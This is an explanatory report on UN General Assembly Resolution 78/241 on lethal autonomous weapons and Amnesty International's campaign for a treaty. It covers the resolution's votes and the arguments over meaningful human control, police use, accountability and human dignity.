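# Amnesty International and UN General Assembly Resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons

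## What Resolution 78/241 says and how it was adopted

Resolution 78/241 is the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The Assembly adopted it on 22 December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Its main practical effect was to commission a report on the views of governments and outside organisations on these weapons. Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. It is a member of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that had more than 250 member organisations in 70 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The resolution brought the subject before a body in which no single government can block a decision. It did not establish the treaty Amnesty wants, but Amnesty used it to press for negotiations.

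### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

Amnesty defines an autonomous weapons system as one that detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor inputs, rather than an immediate human command. A drone circling over a road is under remote control if a soldier watches the video feed, picks out a truck and orders the strike. The same drone is autonomous if its software compares the camera image with a stored profile of a truck and the drone dives on whatever matches. In that case, the soldier chose to launch the drone but does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Human Rights Watch uses a nearly identical definition and adds that some such systems have existed for years, but within narrow limits on type, area, setting and length of operation.

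The UN usually calls autonomous weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The word "lethal" leaves out systems designed only to injure or subdue, which Amnesty also wants a treaty to cover.

Before 2023, governments dealt with autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty in force since 1983. The CCW is meant to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects, according to Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons*. CCW members have held talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014, and the Group of Governmental Experts now conducts them.

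The CCW's members decide by consensus, so one country can stop a proposal that all the others accept. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames this rule for the lack of a substantive outcome and writes that a handful of major military powers have repeatedly used it to block negotiations on a binding instrument. Russia, for one, describes the expert group as a success and wants to keep the rule, though it agrees with Human Rights Watch about how the rule works.

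In the General Assembly, by contrast, all 193 UN members can take part, including those outside the CCW, and a majority can pass a resolution. But a resolution of this kind is a formal expression of opinion that states have no legal duty to follow.

### From joint statement to draft

Austria laid the groundwork for the resolution a year in advance. On 21 October 2022 its disarmament director, Alexander Kmentt, read out the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) on behalf of 70 states in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. Kimball's *Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022) noted that the signatories included the United States. The states said humans needed to exert "appropriate control, judgment, and involvement" over the use of force, and they presented a combination of prohibitions and regulations as the way forward. Article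 36, a non-profit organisation that works on weapons policy, wrote in *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* that the political dynamics around the statement mattered more than its wording. Austria had drafted it for broad appeal, so it left contentious questions open, including what kind of outcome states needed to reach.

In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed in a briefing paper, the New Agenda for Peace, that states agree a treaty by 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots* (2023) traces the deadline to that paper. He repeated it on 5 October in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* quotes the two asking world leaders to open negotiations on "a new legally binding instrument"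 and to finish them by 2026. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* gives the purpose as "to shield present and future" generations. In August 2026 they again called on states to start, saying "Negotiations must begin now" in a statement that appears in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Austria submitted its draft resolution on 11 October, six days after the 2023 appeal. The document is dated 12 October and numbered L.56. The library record of the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), lists 27 original sponsors, among them Germany, Italy, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka. Another 16 joined later, which gave Austria 42 co-sponsors. No permanent member of the Security Council co-sponsored the draft. The text, also available in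 Spanish as the UN General Assembly's *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2023), passed both votes without substantive changes.

### The text

The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), is two pages long. Nine preambular paragraphs give reasons and background, and four numbered operative paragraphs contain the requests and decisions.

In the first preambular paragraph, the Assembly affirms that existing international law applies to autonomous weapons systems, but adds no new rules. It names the UN Charter, international humanitarian law (which governs conduct in armed conflict) and international human rights law (which protects people from abuse by states at all times). The mention of human rights law matters to an organisation like Amnesty because that law also covers policing outside armed conflict.

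In the second paragraph, the Assembly says that new and emerging technologies "hold great promise for the advancement of human welfare" and could in certain circumstances help to protect civilians better in conflict. This refers to such technologies in general, so it is not quite an endorsement of autonomous weapons.

The third and fourth paragraphs cover risks. In the third, the Assembly notes "serious challenges and concerns" about military uses of new technology, including artificial intelligence and autonomy in weapons, from humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives. In the fourth, it names the dangers of an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons, including to armed groups and other non-state actors. These are mostly dangers to security and stability. Only the general words "humanitarian" and "ethical" cover harm to the people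 such a weapon might strike, and the one explicit reference to civilians is in the passage on benefits.

The rest of the preamble is largely a record of earlier work:

- The fifth paragraph welcomes the "significant progress" of the CCW expert group.
- The sixth notes a Human Rights Council resolution of October 2022 on new military technologies, which the Council had adopted by consensus.
- The seventh acknowledges four conferences of 2023, which the Netherlands (with South Korea), Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Trinidad and Tobago hosted.
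- The eighth recognises the contributions of UN bodies, the ICRC, civil society, academia and industry.
- The ninth recognises the Secretary-General's efforts in the New Agenda for Peace.

The resolution mentions the Costa Rican conference, where more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument, but it omits that call. It also mentions the New Agenda for Peace without including its 2026 deadline.

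Operative paragraph 1 stresses the "urgent need" for the international community to address the concerns about autonomous weapons, "in particular through" the CCW expert group in Geneva. That wording kept the group as the main forum and made the text easier to accept for governments that didn't want a rival to it.

In paragraph 2 the Assembly requests that the Secretary-General seek the views of member and observer states on how to address the concerns and on "the role of humans in the use of force". He was to submit a substantive report to the next session reflecting the full range of views received, with the submissions in an annex. In paragraph 3 the Assembly extends the invitation to international and regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. This allowed Amnesty and its coalition to contribute formally, but on narrower terms than governments, since their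 views were to go in the annex, in the original language. In paragraph 4 the Assembly places an item called "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" on the provisional agenda of the next session, which began in September 2024. The 2023 debate had taken place under the general heading of disarmament.

The resolution does not define an autonomous weapon. It uses both "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" without explaining the difference, and China complained about this. It contains no prohibition, moratorium or mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots immediately acknowledged the lack of a mandate. The resolution also does not use the phrase "meaningful human control", the standard that Amnesty wants in law. Its operative requests are addressed to the Secretary-General, and no paragraph obliges a state to change its conduct.

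### The two votes

The First Committee voted on 1 November 2023. Delegations had requested separate votes on 11 of the 13 paragraphs, all except the one on the benefits of technology and the one praising the CCW expert group. The verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), gives the result of each vote.

All 11 paragraphs were retained by wide margins. The reference to the Human Rights Council drew the most opposition, with five votes against (Belarus, India, Mali, North Korea and Russia). Only India voted against the paragraph affirming that international law applies. No state opposed the request for a report, but 16 abstained, the most on any paragraph, including South Africa, which cited the cost and the work already under way in Geneva. The invitation to civil society and others was retained by 152 votes to 3, with Belarus, Mali and Russia against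 and nine abstentions.

The Committee then approved the draft as a whole by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The main objection, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), was that the subject belonged in the CCW. Support for the resolution did not necessarily mean support for a treaty. The United States voted in favour, but its delegate said in the same meeting that the time was not right to begin negotiating one.

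On 17 November, before the full Assembly voted, the CCW's members agreed in Geneva to hold up to 20 days of talks across 2024 and 2025 on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The agreement left open whether the instrument would be binding and did not mandate negotiations on a new protocol.

The Assembly took up most of the First Committee's drafts on 4 December. According to the United Nations, it postponed six of them because of their implications for the UN budget. L.56 was one of the six, since the Secretary-General's report would cost money. The Assembly therefore did not vote on L.56 until 22 December.

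On that day 152 states voted in favour. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. The 11 abstentions came from China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

The resolution received twelve fewer votes in favour in December than it had seven weeks earlier, in November. A comparison of the November list with the December roll call, in the voting record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), suggests that this was mostly due to states not voting rather than to a loss of support. Thirteen states that had voted yes in November did not vote in December: the Bahamas, Belize, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Malawi, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Samoa, Sierra Leone and Timor-Leste. Two more, Madagascar and South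 Sudan, moved from yes to abstention. The Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles, which had not voted in November, voted yes in December. The Gambia had told the Secretariat after the November vote that it had meant to vote yes. Niger moved from no to abstention, and no state moved from yes to no.

The other postponed drafts that went to a vote suggest the same explanation. The table lists votes in the order yes, no, abstain, using figures from the United Nations' *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023).

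| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | Change in votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/237, information security | 112–52–11 | 104–53–7 | −11 |
| 78/238, arms race in outer space | 122–49–7 | 110–49–8 | −11 |
| 78/239, nuclear disarmament verification | 175–0–5 | 167–0–4 | −9 |
| 78/240, legacy of nuclear weapons | 171–4–6 | 161–4–6 | −10 |
| 78/241, lethal autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | −10 |

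Participation fell by about the same amount on all five, regardless of subject or sponsor. By contrast, most of the drafts voted on 4 December gained yes votes between the Committee and the Assembly. The resolution on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, for instance, rose from 161 to 170. Absences therefore probably explain most of the decline on autonomous weapons, and only the shifts by Madagascar and South Sudan look like changes of position. Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Belize, Fiji and Sierra Leone were among the draft's 43 sponsors but cast no vote on 22 December.

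## How Amnesty and Stop Killer Robots responded

Stop Killer Robots, which had lobbied for the resolution, welcomed it in 2023. Amnesty sits on the coalition's steering committee but does not appear to have published its own statement on the November or December vote. The best evidence of Amnesty's view is what it had said about the Geneva talks since 2015 and an article that the president of its French section co-signed in January 2024.

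### Amnesty's path to the General Assembly

Amnesty's first objection to leaving the subject entirely to the CCW concerned policing. The CCW covers only armed conflict, and its first article expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), a briefing published in April during the second round of CCW talks, addressed the uses of force that the convention leaves out. It argued that police use of autonomous weapons, even "less lethal" ones, would be fundamentally incompatible with human rights law. According to the press release for the launch, Amnesty International's *UN*, a trained officer can calm a confrontation, recognise an unlawful order, increase force in steps and answer for a mistake, but a robot could do none of these by itself. Companies in the United States, Britain, Jordan, Israel and Spain were already developing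 police robots that could fire electric-shock darts or tear gas, though these were still operated remotely or triggered by touch.

Amnesty called for a pre-emptive ban on developing, transferring, deploying and using autonomous weapons. Failing that, it supported the moratorium that Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had proposed in 2013, and wanted it to cover less lethal weapons too. It described the CCW talks as an extremely positive step and suggested that the CCW set up an informal working group on human rights. At this stage it also wanted work in other forums, such as the UN Human Rights Council, and wrote that the CCW's mandate "should not prevent work elsewhere".

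Amnesty International was still pressing the CCW three years later. In *UN* (2018), a press release for the expert group's August meeting, it asked states to support negotiations on a ban on fully autonomous weapons. CCW members could have agreed to begin those negotiations that November. Amnesty counted 26 states in favour of a total ban and named France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Britain among the opponents of binding prohibitions. Rasha Abdul Rahim, its adviser on artificial intelligence, said that states had largely overlooked police use, and pointed out that Israel had recently used semi-autonomous drones to fire tear gas at protesters in Gaza.

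A toolkit for student activists by Amnesty International UK (2020) presents the General Assembly as a possible route to a ban on killer robots. The precedents it lists include the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states made through the Assembly in 2017, and the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which willing governments negotiated outside the UN's consensus forums.

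In December 2021, Amnesty gave up on getting a treaty through the CCW. The convention's Sixth Review Conference, a five-day meeting of its members in Geneva, had ended without agreement on rules for autonomous weapons. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* attributes the failure notably to opposition from Russia and the United States, and reports that 68 countries were calling for a legal instrument. A month earlier, Verity Coyle, a senior adviser at Amnesty, had called for a binding treaty in a release by Amnesty International (2021). After the conference she said "it's now time that committed states take the lead on an external process", and cited the landmine and cluster munitions treaties as models. Major military powers stayed out of both, so her proposal implied that a treaty without them would still be worth having.

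Amnesty repeated the point in February 2023, when more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries met in Costa Rica. In Amnesty's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023), Secretary General Agnès Callamard supported their call for binding law and welcomed their decision to work in "alternative forums" beyond the CCW, where talks had stalled. The countries wanted a mix of prohibitions and regulations, so by supporting them Amnesty had also moved away from the total ban it sought in 2015 and 2018.

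Amnesty had good reason to welcome a General Assembly resolution, because the Assembly can discuss policing as well as war and can act without Russia's consent. L.56 offered less than Amnesty had been asking for, since it did not mention policing and left the Geneva expert group as the main forum. Its practical value to Amnesty was that the report and the agenda item gave supporters of a treaty another place to make their case.

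### The coalition and Amnesty's part in it

Amnesty describes itself as a founding member of Stop Killer Robots, and an undated page by Stop Killer Robots calls it a co-founder. However, according to the coalition's launch announcement (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013), representatives of seven organisations set up the campaign in New York on 19 October 2012. All seven were on the nine-member steering committee at the public launch in London in April 2013, but Amnesty was not. "Founding member" therefore probably means that Amnesty joined very early. It was a member by April 2015 and had a seat on the steering committee by October 2018.

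The coalition grew quickly around the time of the resolution, from over 180 member organisations in 2021 to 253 by March 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024). According to its current website, *Less autonomy. More humanity*, it has more than 300 members, and Amnesty is still one of the nine organisations on its steering committee, including Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Mines Action Canada and the Dutch peace organisation PAX.

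The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Terms of Reference* (2018) sets out who could join the coalition and how it made decisions. Non-governmental organisations could join without paying a fee if they committed to its goal. Companies, parliamentarians and government representatives could endorse the goal but not join. The steering committee approved the budget, new members and anything issued in the coalition's name. It decided by consensus where possible and otherwise by a simple majority vote, which the CCW's members cannot use. When the committee decided by email, it counted no reply as agreement.

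Amnesty has a say in the body that approves coalition statements, so it is unlikely to object strongly to them. But under the 2018 rules a statement could go out even if Amnesty had voted against it or not replied, so coalition statements are not evidence of Amnesty's exact position. The rules may have changed since then. Stop Killer Robots reported that in 2025 it became a Swiss association with its own secretariat in Geneva. Before that it had no legal personality, and Mines Action Canada handled its money, most of which came through a Swiss foundation.

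Members of Stop Killer Robots often act together. In November 2021, before the review conference, Amnesty and the coalition ran a joint petition on both websites. They promoted it with Escape the Scan, a social media filter that worked as a game in which users tried to dodge a killer robot's scan before time ran out. Stop Killer Robots (2021) described this as a joint action that Amnesty's support had made possible. National groups also act together. Amnesty UK's Oliver Feeley-Sprague was one of five people who signed a letter to the British government from the UK campaign's steering committee. In the letter, Cole, Donaldson and colleagues (2022) welcomed a "productive relationship" with officials and acknowledged that the two sides' objectives overlapped significantly.

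Amnesty also works on the subject alone, through its arms control team, its technology programme (Amnesty Tech) and its national sections, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018). It published the 2015 briefing and Callamard's statement in its own name, and made its own submission to the Secretary-General in April 2024. In November 2021 it wrote to Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, asking her to support a treaty process, as Amnesty International Australia reported. Amnesty's most distinctive contribution is its argument about policing. Its 2015 briefing concentrated on law enforcement, noting that Human Rights Watch and other coalition members had already examined the use of these weapons in war.

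### The coalition's campaign and its verdict

Stop Killer Robots began campaigning for the resolution before Austria had formally submitted it. The coalition's *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems Gives States Historic Opportunity to #VoteAgainstTheMachine* (2023) pointed out that this would be the first international vote on the subject open to all UN members. A leaflet by Stop Killer Robots (2023) called a resolution "vital" after ten years of talks without concrete outcomes. Both documents presented the vote as a step towards a treaty. The coalition expected the Secretary-General to produce a substantive report "on the way forward", which is more than the adopted text requests.

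The coalition contacted diplomats and officials from 171 states and worked with the resolution's co-sponsors to secure votes. Its members staged public actions in cities including Johannesburg, Oslo and Paris, and projected messages in Manhattan during the Assembly session.

Stop Killer Robots credits this lobbying with the resolution's adoption by "an unprecedented 164 votes". That claim is hard to verify, and any result would have been unprecedented because there was no earlier resolution on the subject. Austria already had ten co-sponsors when the coalition published its appeal, and the coalition wrote that a consultation in Geneva on 20 September had shown broad support. Seventy states had also signed Austria's joint statement a year earlier. The lobbying may well have added votes, but the resolution would probably have passed without it.

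The coalition responded after the First Committee's vote with *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). It called the resolution "a step forward" that built international confidence, but regretted that the text "does not go far enough to call for negotiations". It particularly valued the new agenda item, which would give states another UN platform in 2024. Clare Conboy, the coalition's media manager, told TechInformed that the vote was a significant step towards negotiations and urged states to take the next one. The coalition also warned of terrible consequences in policing and border control. This warning is close to Amnesty's long-standing concern, but TechInformed does not quote Amnesty on the vote and mentions it only once, in a list of those who had called for new law.

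The title of the coalition's statement overstates the vote. Some of the 164 governments that voted yes, including the United States, did not want treaty negotiations. The coalition itself counted 117 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument by March 2024, up from 90 a year earlier. Even if all 117 had voted yes in November, at least 47 of the resolution's supporters had not endorsed a treaty.

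On 3 January 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024), one of the coalition's largest members, published its own response to the December vote. It argued that more than 100 countries regarded a treaty as necessary, urgent and achievable. It also noted that China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, none of which had voted in favour, were investing heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons.

### The appeal to France

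Eight days later Le Monde published *France Should Commit to an International Treaty on Autonomous Weapons* (Fortin, Jeannerod et al., 2024). Jean-Claude Samouiller, the president of Amnesty France, signed it with representatives of Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and the Observatoire des armements, a French research centre on arms. All four signed as members of the campaign. The article addressed the French government, which had voted for the resolution.

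They wrote that the resolution "could pave the way for a treaty". They said the CCW talks had helped states understand the dangers of autonomous weapons and the limits needed on them, but a few countries, "notably Russia and India", had repeatedly blocked negotiations there. They argued that a treaty therefore needed another forum, and that the General Assembly offered "a way out of the deadlock". Amnesty UK had singled out Russia and the United States in 2021, but by the time of the French article the United States had voted for the resolution.

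Fortin and colleagues asked France to take a leading role and support opening treaty negotiations outside the CCW, which they called the only realistic way to get strong legal standards soon. They also wanted France to take up matters that the talks had neglected, such as ethics, human rights and the risk that autonomous weapons would make it easier to start a war. They wrote that all states should set out their positions during 2024 and prepare a negotiating process at the General Assembly session that autumn.

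They also argued that a treaty can change behaviour even among states that refuse to join. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions, they said, had made those weapons harder to export, discouraged manufacturers and financiers, and stigmatised their use. They cited concern over cluster munitions in Ukraine, although neither Russia nor Ukraine belongs to the treaty banning them. The example supports their point about stigma, but the stigma did not stop either country from using the weapons.

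The article also asked France to go well beyond what it had voted for, since a government could support the resolution and still want to keep the subject in Geneva, as France did. In its submission to the Secretary-General, France (2024) supported a two-tier instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, but it wanted discussions to continue within the CCW and suggested an additional protocol to that convention. France thus accepted the general design of the treaty Amnesty sought but rejected the change of forum. In October 2024 Amnesty France's director, Sylvie Brigot, co-signed a second appeal that again urged the government to work through the General Assembly for the swift adoption of a treaty (Bouveret, Jeannerod and Brigot, 2024).

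## The treaty Amnesty wants and its reasons

On 24 April 2024 Amnesty answered the invitation in Resolution 78/241 with a three-page submission to the Secretary-General, *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement*. It outlines a treaty that would cover soldiers and police, but nearly all of the submission's reasoning concerns the police.

### The four parts of the treaty

The treaty Amnesty proposes would:

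- prohibit the development, production, use and trade of systems whose nature rules out meaningful human control over the use of force;
- prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons systems (AWS), meaning those that react to the presence of people or use human characteristics to pick their targets;
- regulate all other autonomous weapons systems;
- create a positive obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force.

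Amnesty does not define meaningful human control in the submission. The term generally means that a person understands, limits and answers for each use of force. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which proposes almost the same treaty, is more specific. Operators must understand how the system works and be able to intervene, the system must be predictable and reliable, and there must be limits on where, for how long and against what it operates. A weapon could meet these conditions without anyone approving each shot.

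One prohibition covers weapons that people cannot control, and the other covers weapons built to target people. A completely predictable weapon would still be illegal if it picked out human targets, so Amnesty needs reasons for the anti-personnel ban that go beyond loss of control. As Human Rights Watch explains, the positive obligation applies to conduct rather than to a type of weapon, so it would also cover technology that the treaty's drafters did not foresee.

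### Three weapons under the scheme

Israel's Iron Dome missile-defence system detects incoming objects by radar, and its software determines from their direction and speed whether to fire. People may be able to oversee such systems, but they monitor and react far less well than the machines do, according to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026). Amnesty would regulate these weapons. Sabeh (2025), in *This is Real Life, Not Science Fiction*, an article for Amnesty's US section, writes that existing missile-defence systems and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) "may not intrinsically lack" meaningful human control. The rules would have to limit how these systems operate so that people can reliably predict the result.

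*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that debris from an interception can kill people on the ground. That would not make an interceptor an anti-personnel weapon under Amnesty's wording, which is based on what triggers the weapon, not on everyone it might harm. On the same reading, states could keep a munition that targets tanks, subject to regulation, even though it would kill the crew.

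The treaty Amnesty wants would completely ban a drone that matches people against a stored profile, such as a pattern of body heat or a way of walking, whether it carried explosives or tear gas. The ban would apply even if an operator had an abort button, because the drone would still be applying force in response to its sensors. It would fall outside the ban only if an operator ordered each strike.

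The same distinction applies to police robots. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) reports that police outside the United States have used robots armed with pepper spray and tear gas, and that the company Axon announced a drone with a Taser before pausing the project. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives attached to a bomb-disposal robot. An officer controlled the robot remotely, so Amnesty's ban would not have applied. The ban would apply to a robot that fired a Taser whenever its software classified someone as a threat, even if the shocks never killed anyone. The autonomy the paper describes is mostly in navigation and patrols, so for police weapons the ban would be largely preventive.

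Lundgren and Wood consider definitions like Amnesty's too broad for most purposes because they include landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades, but they accept that a broad definition may be useful for setting fundamental norms. Human Rights Watch wants a broad definition for a similar reason. It argues that if the treaty covers every system that selects targets by sensor, states have to assess all of them, and a dangerous new design is less likely to escape the rules.

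### Why Amnesty wrote about policing

Amnesty acknowledges in the submission that much of the debate has concerned military use and international humanitarian law. It chose to write about the issues that debate has neglected, as it had in its 2015 briefing. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* supports that choice. It argues that humanitarian law would never be the only legal framework for autonomous weapons and in many cases would not be the main one.

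The legal difference is large. In war, soldiers may attack enemy combatants because they are combatants. Police have a duty to protect the public, including the person in front of them, and whether they may use force depends on what that person is doing at the time. Amnesty relies on two UN standards:

- The Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials (1979) requires officers to serve the community and to respect and protect human dignity.
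- The Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990) require them to try non-violent means first as far as possible, and allow intentional lethal use of firearms only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

Neither is a treaty, but Human Rights Watch uses both to interpret the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which is binding on its members. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the covenant, concluded in 2019 that states should not put weapons lacking human compassion and judgement into operation unless it had been established that their use conforms with the right to life. In 2020 it said that, at protests, police must never use fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force. Amnesty's position is stricter than the committee's because it rejects all police use of autonomous weapons, including less lethal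 ones, regardless of what future tests might show.

Amnesty also makes a practical argument that good policing depends on trust and direct contact with the public, particularly in deprived communities with reason to distrust institutions. It argues that autonomous weapons would depersonalise the most sensitive part of that relationship.

The anti-personnel ban would rule out almost all police use of autonomous weapons, so the treaty would not need a separate chapter on policing. Police use weapons almost exclusively against people, and the ban covers any autonomous weapon that uses sensors to profile, target and apply force to people. States would regulate the few exceptions, such as a system that brings down drones near an airport. This approach works only if the treaty applies outside armed conflict, because the same ban in a protocol limited to war would leave the police free to use these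 weapons.

### Human judgement and the dilemma of adaptation

Amnesty argues that only a human can lawfully decide to use force on a person. In 2015 it stressed that officers can calm a confrontation. In the submission it adds that when force becomes necessary, officers have to judge intentions, the level of threat and group dynamics. It also notes that the Human Rights Committee lists injustice and "lack of predictability" among the elements of an arbitrary killing.

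A manufacturer might try to build a machine that meets this standard. Amnesty's answer is a dilemma:

1. An officer must keep reassessing a situation in order to avoid force or use as little as possible.
2. A pre-programmed machine cannot do this, because its programmers decided on its responses before the encounter began.
3. The manufacturer could instead let the machine adapt in real time to cues such as a change in someone's behaviour.
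4. A machine that adapts to such subtle cues is inherently unpredictable, and so outside meaningful human control.
5. Neither machine can replace the officer's judgement.

A robot with a fixed rule to shock anyone holding a blade within three metres will shock a man even if he has stopped and started to lower his knife. A robot that interprets posture might not, but its operator could not predict which movements it would treat as surrender.

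The fourth step is the weakest, because systems can adapt in more than one way. Lundgren and Wood, who take no side on a ban, argue that a weapon can be autonomous without learning in the field. They think a system that could alter its own program after deployment almost certainly could not pass the testing the law requires, which supports Amnesty's argument. But a system can respond to new information every second while its software stays the same, and engineers can test that software in advance.

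*Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms* (Sinclair, 2018), a law article on American policing, takes this approach, borrowing from the scholar Alan Schuller. Designers would list the variables they expect, work out which ones the robot can observe and which matter to a decision to use force, and program it accordingly. Human Rights Watch argues that nobody could program or train a system for every situation, especially at a crowded protest. The disagreement is partly empirical, since fixed software might be predictable enough for some narrow tasks but not for a street arrest. Amnesty's dilemma doesn't establish where that limit lies.

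### Frightened officers

Human officers also make terrible mistakes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, notes that officers who are in danger, or believe they are, can panic and use lethal force without justification. Its example is Philando Castile, a driver shot dead by a police officer. Reason (2020), a libertarian magazine, describes the argument that a robot would not have shot Castile unless someone had programmed it to. Sinclair adds that robots do not get bored, distracted or scared. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), some would see restricting autonomous weapons as the ethical problem if the weapons did kill fewer innocent people.

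Sinclair proposes that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less lethal it should be. An autonomous robot working alongside a human officer could carry a Taser or pepper spray, but no weapon designed exclusively to kill. This is a serious alternative to Amnesty's ban, though it assumes sensors and AI that can make decisions at least as well as a patrol officer.

Reason objects that the argument assumes perfect ethics and execution. Human Rights Watch agrees that a machine would not act out of fear or anger, but says it would also lack the natural human reluctance to kill. People might also behave differently in front of a robot, and it could mistake their fear for a threat. Weapons labelled "less lethal", including rubber bullets and tear gas, have killed people. Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who had proposed the 2013 moratorium, warned in a report covered by Common Dreams' *police use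 drones may threaten human rights un expert* (2014) that officers may rely on the label and fail to check whether the force is excessive.

Remote control offers much of the same benefit without autonomy. Sinclair notes that an operator away from the scene is in no personal danger and may decide more deliberately. Amnesty's ban would still allow this, so the fear that officers will panic is a better argument for remote control than for letting software decide. However, the Future of Life Institute warns that low risk to the police could make their use of force by robot routine.

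These arguments would not answer someone who had good evidence that an autonomous machine made fewer errors than any human, nearby or remote. Heyns (2017) argues that the rights to life and dignity would forbid full autonomy even then, so the case for a ban would no longer depend on results.

### Accountability

Human rights law binds states and individuals, not machines. Amnesty fears that police use of force without meaningful human control would create an "accountability vacuum", a phrase it takes from Heyns. It cites Principle 24 of the Basic Principles, under which superior officers are responsible if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were using unlawful force and did not do everything in their power to stop or report it. If a superior cannot predict what a machine will do, it is difficult to show that they should have known it would use unlawful force, and victims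 may be left without a remedy.

Others argue that there are still people to hold responsible. *Warfare* points out that a human operator still chose to use the weapon and may be a better candidate for blame than the tool. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) quotes a list of those who may be liable under human rights, criminal or product liability law, including states, commanders, manufacturers and programmers. Sinclair proposes strict civil liability for lethal errors by autonomous police devices, so that a victim's family would not have to prove fault.

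Human Rights Watch agrees that anyone who deliberately used such a weapon to kill unlawfully could probably face criminal charges. But if nobody intended or foresaw the killing, blaming the operator may be unfair, as *Warfare* also recognises. Suing the manufacturer is difficult too, because victims may lack the money or technical information, and American law generally shields defence contractors. That shield covers military equipment, so it would not obviously protect a company selling robots to a city police force.

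Strict liability would solve much of the compensation problem, but it would not punish anyone, and the right to a remedy includes a duty to prosecute arbitrary killings. Accountability is therefore a good reason to ban weapons whose behavior operators cannot predict, but a weaker reason to ban predictable weapons just because they target people.

### Dignity and biometric bias

The dignity argument does apply to predictable weapons. Amnesty's submission supports it mostly by citing authorities. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant both derive rights from inherent human dignity, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights interprets the right to life as protecting a dignified life. Human Rights Watch explains the reasoning more fully. It argues that whether a killing respects dignity depends on the process as well as the outcome, and that the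 process requires someone who understands what a life is worth. A machine cannot understand this, and it reduces its target to data points. On this view, using the weapon is wrong even if it hits only lawful targets.

Critics doubt that the law can use the concept of dignity. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) calls the concept vague and finds little consensus on its meaning. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* makes the more precise objection that supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a property that all autonomous weapons and no other weapons have, and that always conflicts with dignity. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus similarly finds that some of the main ethical arguments fail to separate autonomous weapons from established ones. The objection that a weapon does not understand the value of life, for example, also applies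 to an artillery shell.

The vagueness of dignity is less of a problem for Amnesty's treaty than for its reasoning. A court could apply the anti-personnel ban without defining dignity. It would have to decide whether a weapon reacts to people or uses human characteristics to select them, which is mostly a technical question. Arguments about what machines cannot do get weaker as AI improves, and *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* recommends the dignity argument because it is less open to "technological fixes".

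The dignity argument may also be stronger in policing than in war. *Bez prawa do litości* (2020), a Polish philosophy article, reviews four dignity arguments about combatants and finds that only one, that a machine cannot show mercy, is both valid and independent of other objections. It concludes that this argument is not enough to justify a global ban. Mercy towards an enemy who is still fighting is usually optional in war, but police have a legal duty to spare people where they can, so a machine's inability to hold back matters more in policing.

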